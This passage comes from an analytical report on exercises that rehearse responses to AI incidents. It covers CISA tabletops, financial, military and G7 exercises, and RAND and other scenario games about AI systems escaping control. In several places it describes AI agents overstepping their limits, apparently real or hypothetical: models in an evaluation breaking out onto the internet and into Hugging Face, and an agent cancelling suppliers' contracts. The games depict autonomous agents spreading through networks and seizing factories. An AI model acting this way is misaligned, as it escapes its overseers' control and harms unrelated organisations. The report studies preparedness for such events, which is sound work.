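All these accounts start with a real event and look back to an exercise that preceded it. FEMA's contract for the Hurricane Pam exercise also covered planning for a catastrophic earthquake in the New Madrid Seismic Zone, in the central United States. That earthquake has not happened, so nobody credits the planners with foresight or asks what became of their findings. If a government rehearses ten emergencies and one of them occurs, a list compiled afterwards will include that exercise, which will look like an impressive forecast, and omit the other nine.

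Besides distorting how accurate scenarios appear, this hindsight selection makes neglecting a finding look more harmful than it usually is, because an unrepaired weakness attracts attention only when something exposes it. It also hides successes. If an exercise leads a hospital to replace a faulty generator, the next power cut leaves no incident to investigate.

Hindsight also affects how closely a scenario seems to match the real event. HuffPost described "eerie similarities" between Crimson Contagion and COVID-19. Both began in China and spread with travellers, but the exercise simulated an influenza pandemic, whereas COVID-19 is caused by a coronavirus. Accounts of the AI agent incidents of 2026 will have the same problem if writers search old exercises for the closest match.

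Researchers could avoid much of this by listing every exercise, recording which findings each organisation had fixed before anyone knew what would happen, and then following all the exercises. The Inquiry recommended a single online archive of British exercise reports and action plans so that responders could learn from them. The archive would also give researchers this list if the government included the exercises that no disaster followed.

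## AI incident exercises held by governments and companies

Few exercises about AI incidents have been put on record, and many of those are documented only by a single press release. Organisers usually announced who took part and why the subject was important, but seldom said what the players got wrong. The fullest record comes from two tabletop exercises that CISA held in 2024.

### Reston and San Francisco

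On 13 June 2024, more than 50 AI experts spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, discussing how they would respond to a cyberattack on an AI system. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which plans for cyber emergencies with companies, ran the session. Participants came from OpenAI, Nvidia, several cloud providers, AI security start-ups, the FBI, the NSA and the Department of Defense.

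According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), CISA did not at first say what incident the players had faced, but it later published the scenario. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, a notice for water utilities, describes three modules, each with injects, discussion questions and desired outcomes for the discussion. These outcomes are looser than the expected responses on a master scenario events list. For example, players might agree that a developer should warn its customers early, but no one would have to write the warning or find out which customers use the affected model.

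WaterISAC encouraged its members to consider using the scenario in their own exercises. Few small water companies could assemble a planning team that knows this much about AI, but any of them can reuse the injects.

The players in Reston had enough time to compare procedures but not to investigate a damaged model. The exercise fit three modules and the opening and closing speeches into four hours, which left at most 80 minutes for each module. If 50 people had shared the four hours equally, each would have spoken for less than five minutes.

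CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the aims as exploring what information the parties could share, examining how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident, finding weaknesses in existing plans, and assessing what each side needed from the other. Like the objectives of Cyber Storm IX, these aims have no deadline or standard. Their absence is easier to defend here because no common procedure for AI incidents existed, and the participants had come partly to help write one.

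The most concrete result, described to Axios by JCDC official Clayton Romans, was that CISA learned whom to contact at the companies and the companies learned whom to contact in government. This is modest but useful, because exercises often stall when participants lack contact details. Those details also go out of date quickly. CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025, and the AI companies have been hiring and reorganising since.

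After the exercise, a participant from Cisco stressed trust, information sharing and the security of the AI supply chain, which consists of the open-source models and software libraries that companies use to build their own systems. If an attacker alters a popular model, every company that downloads it may be affected, and none of them may know who else downloaded it. The advice is sound, but a well-informed person could have written most of it before the exercise, and it doesn't mention any decision that the players found difficult or got wrong.

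JCDC held the second exercise in September 2024 at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data for AI models. The scenario concerned the financial sector, and the players included operators of critical infrastructure that used AI in their own work. Including them was important because most of the companies in Reston built or protected AI systems, while the first to notice a problem might well be a company that uses them, such as a bank that sees odd transactions.

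CISA used the second session, in San Francisco, to test a draft of its playbook for AI incidents. Within about three months, it had held a discussion, written a procedure and shown it to a partly different group, which is a better sequence than many exercise programmes follow. Cisco, which also took part in the session, said the process had made the playbook practical. The test was only a tabletop exercise, so nobody had to put the draft into practice. CISA's page for the series links to the first scenario but not the second, and has no link to an after-action report for either session, so outsiders cannot tell which parts of the draft failed.

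### What reached the playbook

CISA planned to publish an "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook" by the end of 2024 and released it in January 2025 as the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. CISA credited about 150 specialists from the two exercises, which implies that around 100 attended the second if few people went to both.

The playbook is mainly a guide to sharing information, which was also the main subject of the exercises' objectives. It describes what a company might report about an attack on an AI system and what CISA may then do, such as warning other organisations. Everything in it is voluntary. It is much less help to an engineer who has to decide whether a corrupted model can be repaired or must be retrained.

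Suppose Northfield Foods, the invented grocery distributor, uses an AI model to forecast each shop's sales. An intruder corrupts the sales data the model learns from, and a village shop that sells 200 yoghurts a week receives 9,000. With the playbook, Northfield's security team would know what to send to CISA, and CISA might recognise the method from an incident at another grocer.

Now suppose that nobody has tampered with anything. Northfield has allowed an AI agent to reorder stock, and the agent cancels three suppliers' contracts to reduce waste. CISA wrote the playbook for security incidents, so it fits this case poorly. Northfield has no intruder or stolen password to report, but other companies that use the same agent would still want the warning.

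Even when the incident is an attack, how a company reports it depends on lawyers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats, but Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. A company attacked in those weeks would have had less legal protection when following the same checklist. None of the published exercise objectives mentions lawyers, although participants in Cyber Storm IX had been unsure when to involve them.

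Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said that the playbook "will be regularly updated". CISA does not appear to have published a revised edition or held a third exercise in the series. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asked for AI to be added to CISA's general playbooks for incidents and vulnerabilities, which are separate from the AI playbook. There is no public account of anyone following the AI playbook in a real incident, but companies that report attacks usually do so in confidence, so this is limited evidence of neglect.

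In October 2026 CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency was preparing tabletop exercises to help infrastructure operators isolate compromised systems and restore essential services. MeriTalk's report, *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*, does not mention AI. The emphasis on recovery may be reasonable, since a water company that can run its pumps by hand is safer whatever has got into its network. But the exercises will not test whether the company's staff know about the AI playbook.

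### Rehearsing for faster attacks

Exercises about criminals or foreign states using AI have been easier to organise, because players already know what cyberattacks and fraud look like. FS-ISAC (2024), an association through which financial companies share threat information, offered its members in Asia and the Pacific a four-hour tabletop exercise in July 2024. In its scenario, countries under sanctions used AI and deepfakes to defraud the financial sector and spread panic.

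A version for the Americas followed in October. In its scenario, attackers combined deepfakes and trading algorithms to turn the public against financial firms. FS-ISAC invited staff who worked on AI, liquidity (having enough cash available) and the company's reputation. This mixture is sensible because if a fake video of a chief executive starts a run on a bank, security analysts can help show that it is fake, but other staff have to find the cash and reassure depositors. FS-ISAC announced both events publicly but kept the discussions for its members.

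The US government has held a similar discussion about its own networks. FedScoop's *White House looks to pilot AI, ‘empower CISOs’* reported that Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, brought together more than 60 cybersecurity leaders and specialists from civilian agencies to discuss faster attacks that can hit many targets. Afterwards he said agencies could no longer respond to a massive incident by "sharing emails and phone calls and PDF files". He wanted security chiefs to be able to make strategic decisions at a moment's notice. He also said agencies had already begun to act on some of the findings.

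Real attacks have since made such scenarios more plausible. On 30 November 2026, CISA warned that it had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that uses language models to automate stages of an intrusion. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, the agency said that these tools let attackers work faster and reach more victims, using the same methods and exploiting the same weaknesses as before. CISA urged organisations to rehearse their response plans regularly and to decide in advance who may order a system disconnected.

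If CISA is right about the methods, an organisation can reuse a scenario it already has for human attackers and allow less time to respond. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Elastic sells products for detecting such attacks, but the figure is still useful for planning. In a functional exercise held at three in the morning, the analyst on duty might find that the only person who can authorise a shutdown is asleep.

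### Executives at the Pentagon

The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) reports that 14 senior cybersecurity executives spent half a day at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. They came from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, helped design and moderate the exercise.

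The scenario was a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific. An adversary used AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting the attacks faster than human defenders could respond. The executives had to identify existing AI tools that would help and consider how the Army could use them on a mix of old and new networks. They also looked at policies that might slow adoption.

In FEMA's terms, this was closer to a workshop than a test of anyone's response. The Army asked for suggestions from companies that sell the products, so they had a reason to recommend their own. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said he took away 19 items and that none was a specific product, which eases that concern somewhat. The Army has not published the list.

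The Army has the money and authority to act on some of the findings, and said it intended to try promising tools within 30 to 90 days. An earlier exercise, in September 2025, brought together about 15 chief executives and led to a programme for supplying AI models to front-line units, automating budget work and managing supply chains. Many improvement plans never reach this stage. However, none of those three projects was about responding to an incident, and buying tools is easier than changing how people behave during an attack at night.

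Eubank distinguished between human speed, machine speed and organisational speed. A defensive agent may find an intruder in seconds and then wait hours for permission to disconnect a server. Giving the agent more authority would shorten the wait, but the agent might then disconnect the wrong server in the middle of a war. The Army's account mentions no inject in which a defensive agent made a mistake. One would have been easy to add, and the people best able to judge it were already present.

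### A Taiwan crisis for members of Congress

Three months later, on 21 July 2026, members of two committees of the House of Representatives took the roles of US officials and policy advisers in a war game run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The public could watch the speeches but not the game, according to CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026). The House Committee on Homeland Security said in *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) that the members were considering what would follow if China obtained AI as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding flaws in software.

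The game's scenario began in the summer of 2027 with a huge Chinese military exercise around Taiwan. Beijing avoided the word "blockade", so the players could not be sure whether it meant to intimidate the island, isolate it or invade. They then learned that Chinese hackers were probably attacking the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need. Some attacks caused immediate disruption, while others seemed designed to keep access for later use.

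The players had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that own them, and whether moving US forces would deter China or make the crisis worse. Reporters saw a summary before the game started, and a copy of the committee's statement on EIN Presswire quotes their accounts. AI featured in attacks that used stolen credentials, in interference with logistics and routing, and in a disinformation campaign. The last scenario was a prompt injection.

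An AI agent also played the attacker. CSIS had trained it on academic research and public documents about American and Chinese cyber strategy. Unlike a fixed list of injects, an agent can respond to whatever the players decide, and it can play as many games as the organiser wants. But this one learned about China only from published material, so it is more likely to reproduce a known strategy than to surprise the players. Organisers who use such an agent should have people who know China check its moves.

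Representative Michael McCaul, who led the players, drew lessons about policy. He doubted that the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were making full use of such agents to learn how an adversary responds to decisions. He suggested exploring the inclusion of cyber weapons in the military equipment that the United States sells or finances for allies, and he said Taiwan was badly prepared. These are reasonable lessons for a legislator to draw from a war game, but they are little evidence of how the government would respond to the attack, because members of Congress would not be running the response.

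McCaul was less clear about how urgent the danger was. He said in the committee's statement that China was "no longer months behind" in AI, but told the players that it was three to five months behind. The scenario does not depend on which statement is right, because CSIS set it a year in the future.

By coincidence, a real incident became public the same week, when OpenAI revealed that models in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had found a way onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *Red Kraken*, CSIS's later write-up of the exercise, begins with that break-in and uses it as a reason to study American defences. The comparison is fair from the victim's side, since an intrusion by an AI agent looks much like any other, but it is less helpful for deciding how to respond. The players in Washington could threaten Beijing or negotiate with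 it, but no government had ordered the attack in the OpenAI case, and the organisation to contact was an American company.

### Finance ministries

The finance ministries and central banks of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, already rehearse for cyberattacks together. On 18 May 2026, they simulated a large attack across all seven countries with banking supervisors and market authorities. HM Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) does not mention AI in the scenario, but it reports that the exercise tested improvements identified in earlier simulations and workshops, including some to crisis communication. Repeat tests of this kind are rare. The Treasury does not say whether the improvements worked.

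In October the ministers agreed to hold exercises specifically about advanced AI. Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister, announced the decision after a meeting in Bangkok. A Japanese official said that the G7's finance authorities would design the exercises, use them to test their procedures, and then revise their manuals. Private banks might take part in some of the exercises, according to *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks* in The Indian Express.

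*Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, gives more detail on the planned G7 exercises, citing the Financial Times. A person familiar with the talks compared the exercises to pilots practising emergencies in a flight simulator. Possible scenarios included an attacker using AI to strengthen a cyberattack, and an attack on infrastructure connected with AI.

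LB.ua also reported that in 2026 attackers used more than 70 per cent of exploited flaws on or before the day the flaws became public, up from about 20 per cent in 2018. Many cyber exercises open with an official warning about a new flaw, which players then hurry to patch, but it would be more realistic to start with the attackers already inside the system.

Some banking regulators also worry that AI agents acting without permission could undermine financial stability, which neither of the scenarios mentioned by LB.ua covers. If several banks let the same model manage their cash, and it responded to a false rumour by withdrawing their money from the same weak institution, it would cause a bank run with no attacker involved. The G7 has not said when the first exercise will take place, so its members still have time to include a scenario like this.

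### NATO and the AI safety institutes

Organisers of NATO exercises disagree about how much AI to include. In November 2026, participants built AI agents at Crossed Swords, an annual exercise run by the NATO-affiliated centre in Tallinn. It trains people who carry out cyber operations, so they have good reason to learn what the tools can do. Cyber Coalition, the alliance's large defensive exercise in December, reportedly left AI out.

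That omission may be reasonable, since Cyber Coalition exists mainly to practise cooperation between national defenders, and CISA's warning suggests that attackers with AI still use familiar methods. Adding an AI agent to the scenario will not help countries that cannot exchange information about an ordinary intrusion. But without one, the exercise cannot show whether they can exchange information fast enough to respond to an attack by an AI agent.

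AI safety institutes from Singapore, Japan and other countries have held several "joint testing exercises", in which researchers run the same tests on AI models and compare their methods. The results can help governments agree on how to measure a model's behaviour, for instance in different languages. Participants do not respond to an incident, so these are not incident exercises like the one in Reston.

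### What AI companies rehearse

AI companies have said even less about their own exercises than governments have. In October 2026 Axios reported that executives were working through scenarios for a catastrophic event involving AI, mainly its political aftermath. OpenAI confirmed that it held "preparedness exercises", but it is unclear from that phrase what form they took.

Companies have good reason to rehearse the political response to an AI disaster. Legislators might demand that a company switch off its models within hours, and executives who had never discussed this would probably decide badly. But victims would need other things first, such as a list of the systems an agent had entered and someone authorised to give it to them. A company that practises for congressional hearings should also practise giving victims this help.

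Some companies have made more specific promises. OpenAI said in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, that an internal safety group would call for "safety drills", with a recommended minimum of one a year. The drills were meant to build default responses to fast-moving emergencies and to test whether those responses held up under commercial pressure. The effect of commercial pressure is well worth testing but hard to simulate, because participants know that the company won't really lose customers. The April 2025 version appears to have dropped the commitment.

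In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to write procedures for several kinds of incident and to run exercises to check that it was ready. Its examples were having to pause a model's training, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and severe jailbreaks, in which users defeat a model's safeguards. None of the examples involved an agent leaving its test environment and breaking into another company, although Anthropic later had incidents of that kind.

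Neither company has published an after-action report from such a drill. Companies have good reason to keep some details secret, because a description of who can shut down a model and how long it takes would be useful to an attacker. A company could still publish the type of exercise, its objective, which outsiders took part, and how many corrective actions it had completed. Without at least that information, readers can't easily tell whether a promise to hold drills does more than reassure them.

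The companies also cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats to their models and flaws in them. They could test this agreement in an afternoon exercise that checks whether a warning from one company reaches the right engineer at another, and how long legal review takes.

### Few duties to hold exercises

Laws written for advanced AI mostly require documents and reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they would identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must report an incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the act does not require them to practise any of these steps.

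The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. Its staff therefore know how to run an exercise, but they have little experience of handling this new kind of report. The office could test the reporting route cheaply by asking a developer to send a report marked as practice on a Sunday evening and checking who reads it.

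New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and likewise relies on written plans. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers that sign it two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm, with the shortest deadline for disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the code, companies should also test their security, for example by hiring people to attack their systems, but they have no clear duty to rehearse their response to an incident.

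European banks work under stricter rules. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires most financial companies to test their continuity and response plans for important computer systems at least once a year, including against cyberattacks. A bank that depends on an AI model could therefore have to rehearse losing access to it, but the EU's AI rules do not require the model's developer to take part.

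Legislators may have been wise not to require graded drills yet, since there is no settled procedure to grade them against. But a law could require companies to hold some kind of exercise each year and disclose what kind it was, without prescribing the right response, and this would cost a large developer very little.

### Exercises by the role of AI

The table covers exercises that organisers have described in public, along with plans and promises where nothing firmer exists.

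| Role of AI | Governments and industry groups | AI companies' own rehearsals | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of an attack | CISA, June and September 2024; prompt injection in the congressional game, July 2026; a possible G7 scenario | Anthropic's 2024 promise covered stolen weights and jailbreaks | After-action reports from CISA; results of any drills at Anthropic |
| Attacker's tool | FS-ISAC, July and October 2024; Army, April 2026; congressional game, July 2026; Crossed Swords, November 2026; a possible G7 scenario | Empty | FS-ISAC's findings; the Army's 19 items |
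| Source of the harm | Empty | Unclear: OpenAI has not said what its "preparedness exercises" cover | The form, scenarios and results of OpenAI's exercises |

A cell may be empty because the exercises were private, especially at companies, which have little reason to advertise that they are worried. Material for the bottom row also exists. Anyone can play In-Q-Tel's scenario about the biased deepfake detector, and research organisations such as RAND and the Institute for Security and Technology have run games about AI systems that escape control.

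The gap among governments probably comes from how they assign responsibilities. CISA and the G7's cyber group exist to deal with cyberattacks, so they write scenarios with attackers in them. An agent that exceeds its task without damaging a network may not clearly belong to any agency, which would leave no one to sponsor an exercise about it.

Developers might also be reluctant to join. A company that plays the victim of a Chinese attack risks little embarrassment, but in an exercise about its own agent it would have to explain, in front of officials and customers, why it had not noticed what the agent was doing. Exercises also usually leave out the organisations that an agent harms. The second CISA exercise included companies that use AI, but no public exercise has had a developer and an unrelated organisation respond together to a scenario in which the developer's agent has broken into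 the organisation's systems.

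## Scenario games about loss of control and advanced AI

Research organisations have been more willing than governments to rehearse for AI systems that escape control, but mostly through scenario games. Players explore choices in an invented future, often in the role of someone more powerful than themselves, rather than test an existing plan. In Cyber Storm, a grocery chain's engineer plays herself at her own desk, and an evaluator can compare her actions with her company's procedure. In a scenario game, a law student may play the Treasury secretary in a crisis for which the Treasury has no procedure. If he hesitates, the problem may well be difficult, but his hesitation doesn't show how the Treasury would handle it.

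Planners have no past response to copy, so they can reasonably start with games about loss of control. In this situation, an AI system operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. This is much worse than a typical control incident, in which the operator can still switch the agent off.

### How a RAND game runs

RAND, a non-profit American policy research organisation, runs a large series of "Day After AGI" games. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though experts disagree about the definition. RAND's earlier *Strategic Information Warfare* reports on exercises in the same format about attacks on the information systems behind electricity, money and air traffic.

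Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the AI games in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They argue that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the US government to manage mainly through laws passed in advance, so policy will probably develop through crises. Officials can still prepare for those crises without knowing which ones will happen.

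Each game lasts two hours. Ten to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. Players don't need to prepare. They represent their department's interests without imitating any real office-holder. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

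In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, an expert briefs the players on a huge cyberattack carried out through self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss whom to suspect, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents acting on their own were behind the attack, have spread through networks worldwide and have begun to take over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their aims are unknown. The players advise the president again, then review their earlier decisions. In some runs, they also work backwards from the crisis to identify what might have prevented it.

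A notetaker records the discussion. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs and look for the judgements that players' advice depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the playbooks players thought somebody should write.

The four runs of Robot Insurgency had 50 players in total, 17 of them current or former government officials and 33 analysts. One group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had nine junior analysts among its 12 players. Smith and colleagues often say how many groups raised a point but not which ones, so readers can't tell whether officials and junior analysts saw the crisis differently. Publishing which groups raised each point would be easy to do without naming anyone, and it would help readers decide how much weight to give each finding.

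### What recurs in RAND's games

RAND's after-action reports on four of its scenarios cover 27 runs.

| Scenario | Runs | The crisis | What the players found hard to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, then an American company claims to have reached it | How much the first country to build AGI would gain, and how much time was left to act |
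| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Uncontrolled AI agents attack machines and infrastructure | Who was responsible, and so whether to confront China or work with it |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | A virus made with AI escapes and causes a pandemic while others seek similar weapons | Whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | China exploits American anger about AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure | Where protest ended and foreign attack began |

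Players had trouble with attribution, or working out who was responsible, in two of these scenarios. In Robot Insurgency, players who suspected China saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If AI agents had acted alone, players wanted China's help to close networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly do both at once, so players also looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Such responses would also help the victims of much smaller incidents, such as the maintainer who received malicious code from the British test agent.

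RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND's own researchers. They faced a Chinese influence campaign that played on Americans' fears about AI safety and losing their jobs to AI. Protest, foreign influence, computer intrusion and sabotage were hard to tell apart, and players struggled to decide in time who was responsible and what to do.

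Some of this difficulty came from the design of Robot Insurgency, in which RAND withheld the attacker's identity during the first turn. Players predictably wanted to know it, but how much else depended on the answer is more informative. RAND did not need to hide anything for players to face the other problem, which they had to work out for themselves: two sensible responses were incompatible.

RAND also found critical gaps in federal-state coordination in the Societal Warfare games. State and local officials might be the first to face such a campaign, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems involved. RAND recommends naming a lead in advance for campaigns that cross jurisdictions. The recommendation is sensible, and the confusion after Hurricane Katrina makes the problem plausible. But all the players had federal roles, so the finding records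 what they expected to go wrong. A functional exercise with a real state emergency office could test whether these coordination problems occur.

Players in both scenarios wanted playbooks. RAND recommends writing them for risk management and incident response, and the players in Robot Insurgency wanted plans for talking to the public, contacting foreign governments, shutting down vulnerable infrastructure and fighting an opponent that exists mainly on computer networks. They were less clear about what the playbooks should say. Two groups discussed the public's role, and neither reached agreement. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery. The discussions were still helpful because they identified a choice that a playbook must settle.

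Every group in Robot Insurgency wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. Their ideas for counterattack ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would also damage electronics that people needed. One group pointed out that agents spread this widely would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks that the rest of the response relied on.

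*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 119 participants in the Viral Uplift games gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. These would also help in a natural epidemic, so a government can act on the advice even if it thinks the scenario is unlikely.

Much of what players favored in the Two Moonshots game depended on what they already believed. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Even how much time players thought they had depended on how they defined AGI. The game revealed this disagreement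 but could not settle it, because the disputed facts were about a technology that did not exist.

### A suspected loss of control at a laboratory

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency knew from the start that something terrible had happened, but a real response to loss of control might begin with a rumour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation held on 8 April 2025 alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Participants played US agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors, including China. The simulation began with ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system.

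The scenario then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had developed AGI. Teams had to judge whether the intelligence was true, how to contain the problem, what response would be proportionate and what the law allowed. Starting with an unconfirmed report is a good choice, because responders risk acting too late if they wait for proof and shutting down a laboratory needlessly if they don't. But the roles that the Institute for Security and Technology names do not include the laboratory, whose staff would hold most of the evidence and might disagree about what it meant. Adding Chinese AGI also made the crisis much more about diplomacy. A game with the laboratory's engineers, lawyers and chief executive as players would probably have been duller but more instructive about the first few hours.

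One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such contingencies. This was slightly too strong, since CISA had published its AI playbook three months earlier, though the playbook would have been little use here. Huang also doubted that anyone could write a plan for every scenario. He is surely right, but a partial plan would still be useful. It could at least specify who may inspect the laboratory's records, who can order a shutdown, and which actions are worth taking while the facts are uncertain.

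The institute concluded that existing models of crisis response may not be equipped for the speed and ambiguity of AI-driven threats. Its account omits how many people played, what the teams decided and how long they took, so outsiders can't check the claim about speed.

### Games about the race to build AI

Intelligence Rising covers several years, a longer period than these crisis games. Players compete as governments, such as the United States and China, and as AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version after 30 game events. It recommends role-play for education, for identifying important decisions and for exploring plausible futures, and cites its record of useful forecasting in fields such as business and politics. That record is only partly reassuring, because most of the futures in this game cannot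 yet be checked against real outcomes, as a forecast about a business negotiation soon can be.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years. Races between the players tended to be destabilising. International agreements often emerged but were hard to keep robust, cybersecurity played a critical part, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game dramatically. These patterns are more believable because they recurred with many different groups. Still, the game gives players rivals and a technology to compete over, so it is better evidence about what happens within a race than about whether there will be one.

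The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used games to help write *AI 2027*, a story in which AI systems overtake people within a few years. In one ending the systems take over, and in the other, developers slow down in time to prevent it. The writers drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. Games can improve a story because someone playing the Chinese leadership, for instance, may do something the writers hadn't considered. But the two endings don't show how many of the games finished in each way.

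Kokotajlo and Lifland, who helped write the story, acknowledge that it shows "something like our mode", meaning roughly the single most likely course of events. Their median date for AGI, by which they thought its arrival was as likely as not, was somewhat later, so the story is not their central estimate. The mode and median can differ when a forecast has a long tail. For example, a forecaster might think 2027 is the most likely year for AGI but give it only a 20 per cent chance, with the rest spread mostly over later years. A game set in 2027 would then depict something the forecaster thinks probably won't happen that year.

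### Assumptions, players and notes

Scenario games have three weaknesses as evidence: the author chooses the crisis, interested people choose to play, and researchers interpret the discussion. Robot Insurgency makes loss of control certain by the second turn, and Smith and colleagues say they chose to "lean into" that risk. Because every group had to face loss of control, the games cannot show that it is likely. The donors Smith and colleagues list include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, and there is no sign that they influenced these.

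Less visible assumptions can matter just as much. For example, if one person plays "the AI", that AI has a single set of aims. A world with thousands of AI agents working for different people might give responders more chances, since some agents could help contain the others, or it might be far harder to manage. Players can't find out which is true if the game's designers have already settled the question in the rules.

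The players are also an unusual group. RAND invited people whose offices dealt with AI or national security, then added others whom invitees recommended or who had shown an interest in AI. People who dismiss AGI are less likely to take part. Some skeptics will hold office in a real crisis, however, so a game without them may make agreement look easier than it would be.

After a game, the researchers have to interpret what players said. RAND's notetakers record requests for capabilities and playbooks, including those that a discussion only implied. If a player asks, "Which data centres are affected?", one notetaker may record a question, while another may write that the country needs a new capability for rapid AI analysis. RAND used a standard template for Societal Warfare, which should make the notes more consistent, but notetakers who are given a space for playbooks will tend to fill it.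 In Intelligence Rising, facilitators describe games they ran themselves, so they are most likely to remember the dramatic ones.

Facilitators affect the game too. In the AI Futures game, which can last more than six hours, players may try something that no rule covers, and the game master has to decide quickly how the world responds. The players then react to that ruling. If every attempt to negotiate with the AI fails because one game master thinks it should, the failures only show what that game master believes.

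The designers have replied to several of these objections. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, says that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". By that standard, a game can be useful even if its crisis never happens, just as a fire drill is useful in a building that never burns down. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the games as forecasts, but it isn't evidence that the games make people better prepared. Showing that would take a controlled study.

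RAND says it wants as many kinds of player as possible because nobody knows yet which expertise matters. The short format helps, since a former deputy secretary may spare two hours but not two days. A broad mix of players is useful for finding ideas, as a junior analyst may well notice something a deputy secretary misses. But breadth is a weaker justification for the choice of players when researchers use the same discussions to describe what the US government would do.

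RAND also plans to change the scenario and see what difference it makes. Future players in Robot Insurgency might be able to identify the attacker quickly, or might criticise an existing playbook. If players who know the culprit still can't agree on a response, then faster attribution is less valuable than the first four groups believed. Varying the scenario is a better use of repeated games than collecting more lists of requests.

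Another partial remedy is to combine games with other evidence. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) used five tabletop exercises, interviews and a literature review to examine how businesses and civil society could reduce the risks of AI. An interviewee who does the job that a player is simulating can say whether a problem in the game would really arise.

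### How many games are enough

Repeating a game gives a rare failure more chances to appear, and how many runs are enough depends on what the organisers hope to find. Girven reported 52 runs of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

Suppose that a particular coordination failure, such as two agencies each assuming that the other has warned the victims, appears in 20 per cent of plays. One game will miss it 80 per cent of the time. If the plays are independent, the chance that seven games all miss it is 0.8 multiplied by itself seven times, or about 21 per cent. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

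1 − 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.79, or 79 per cent

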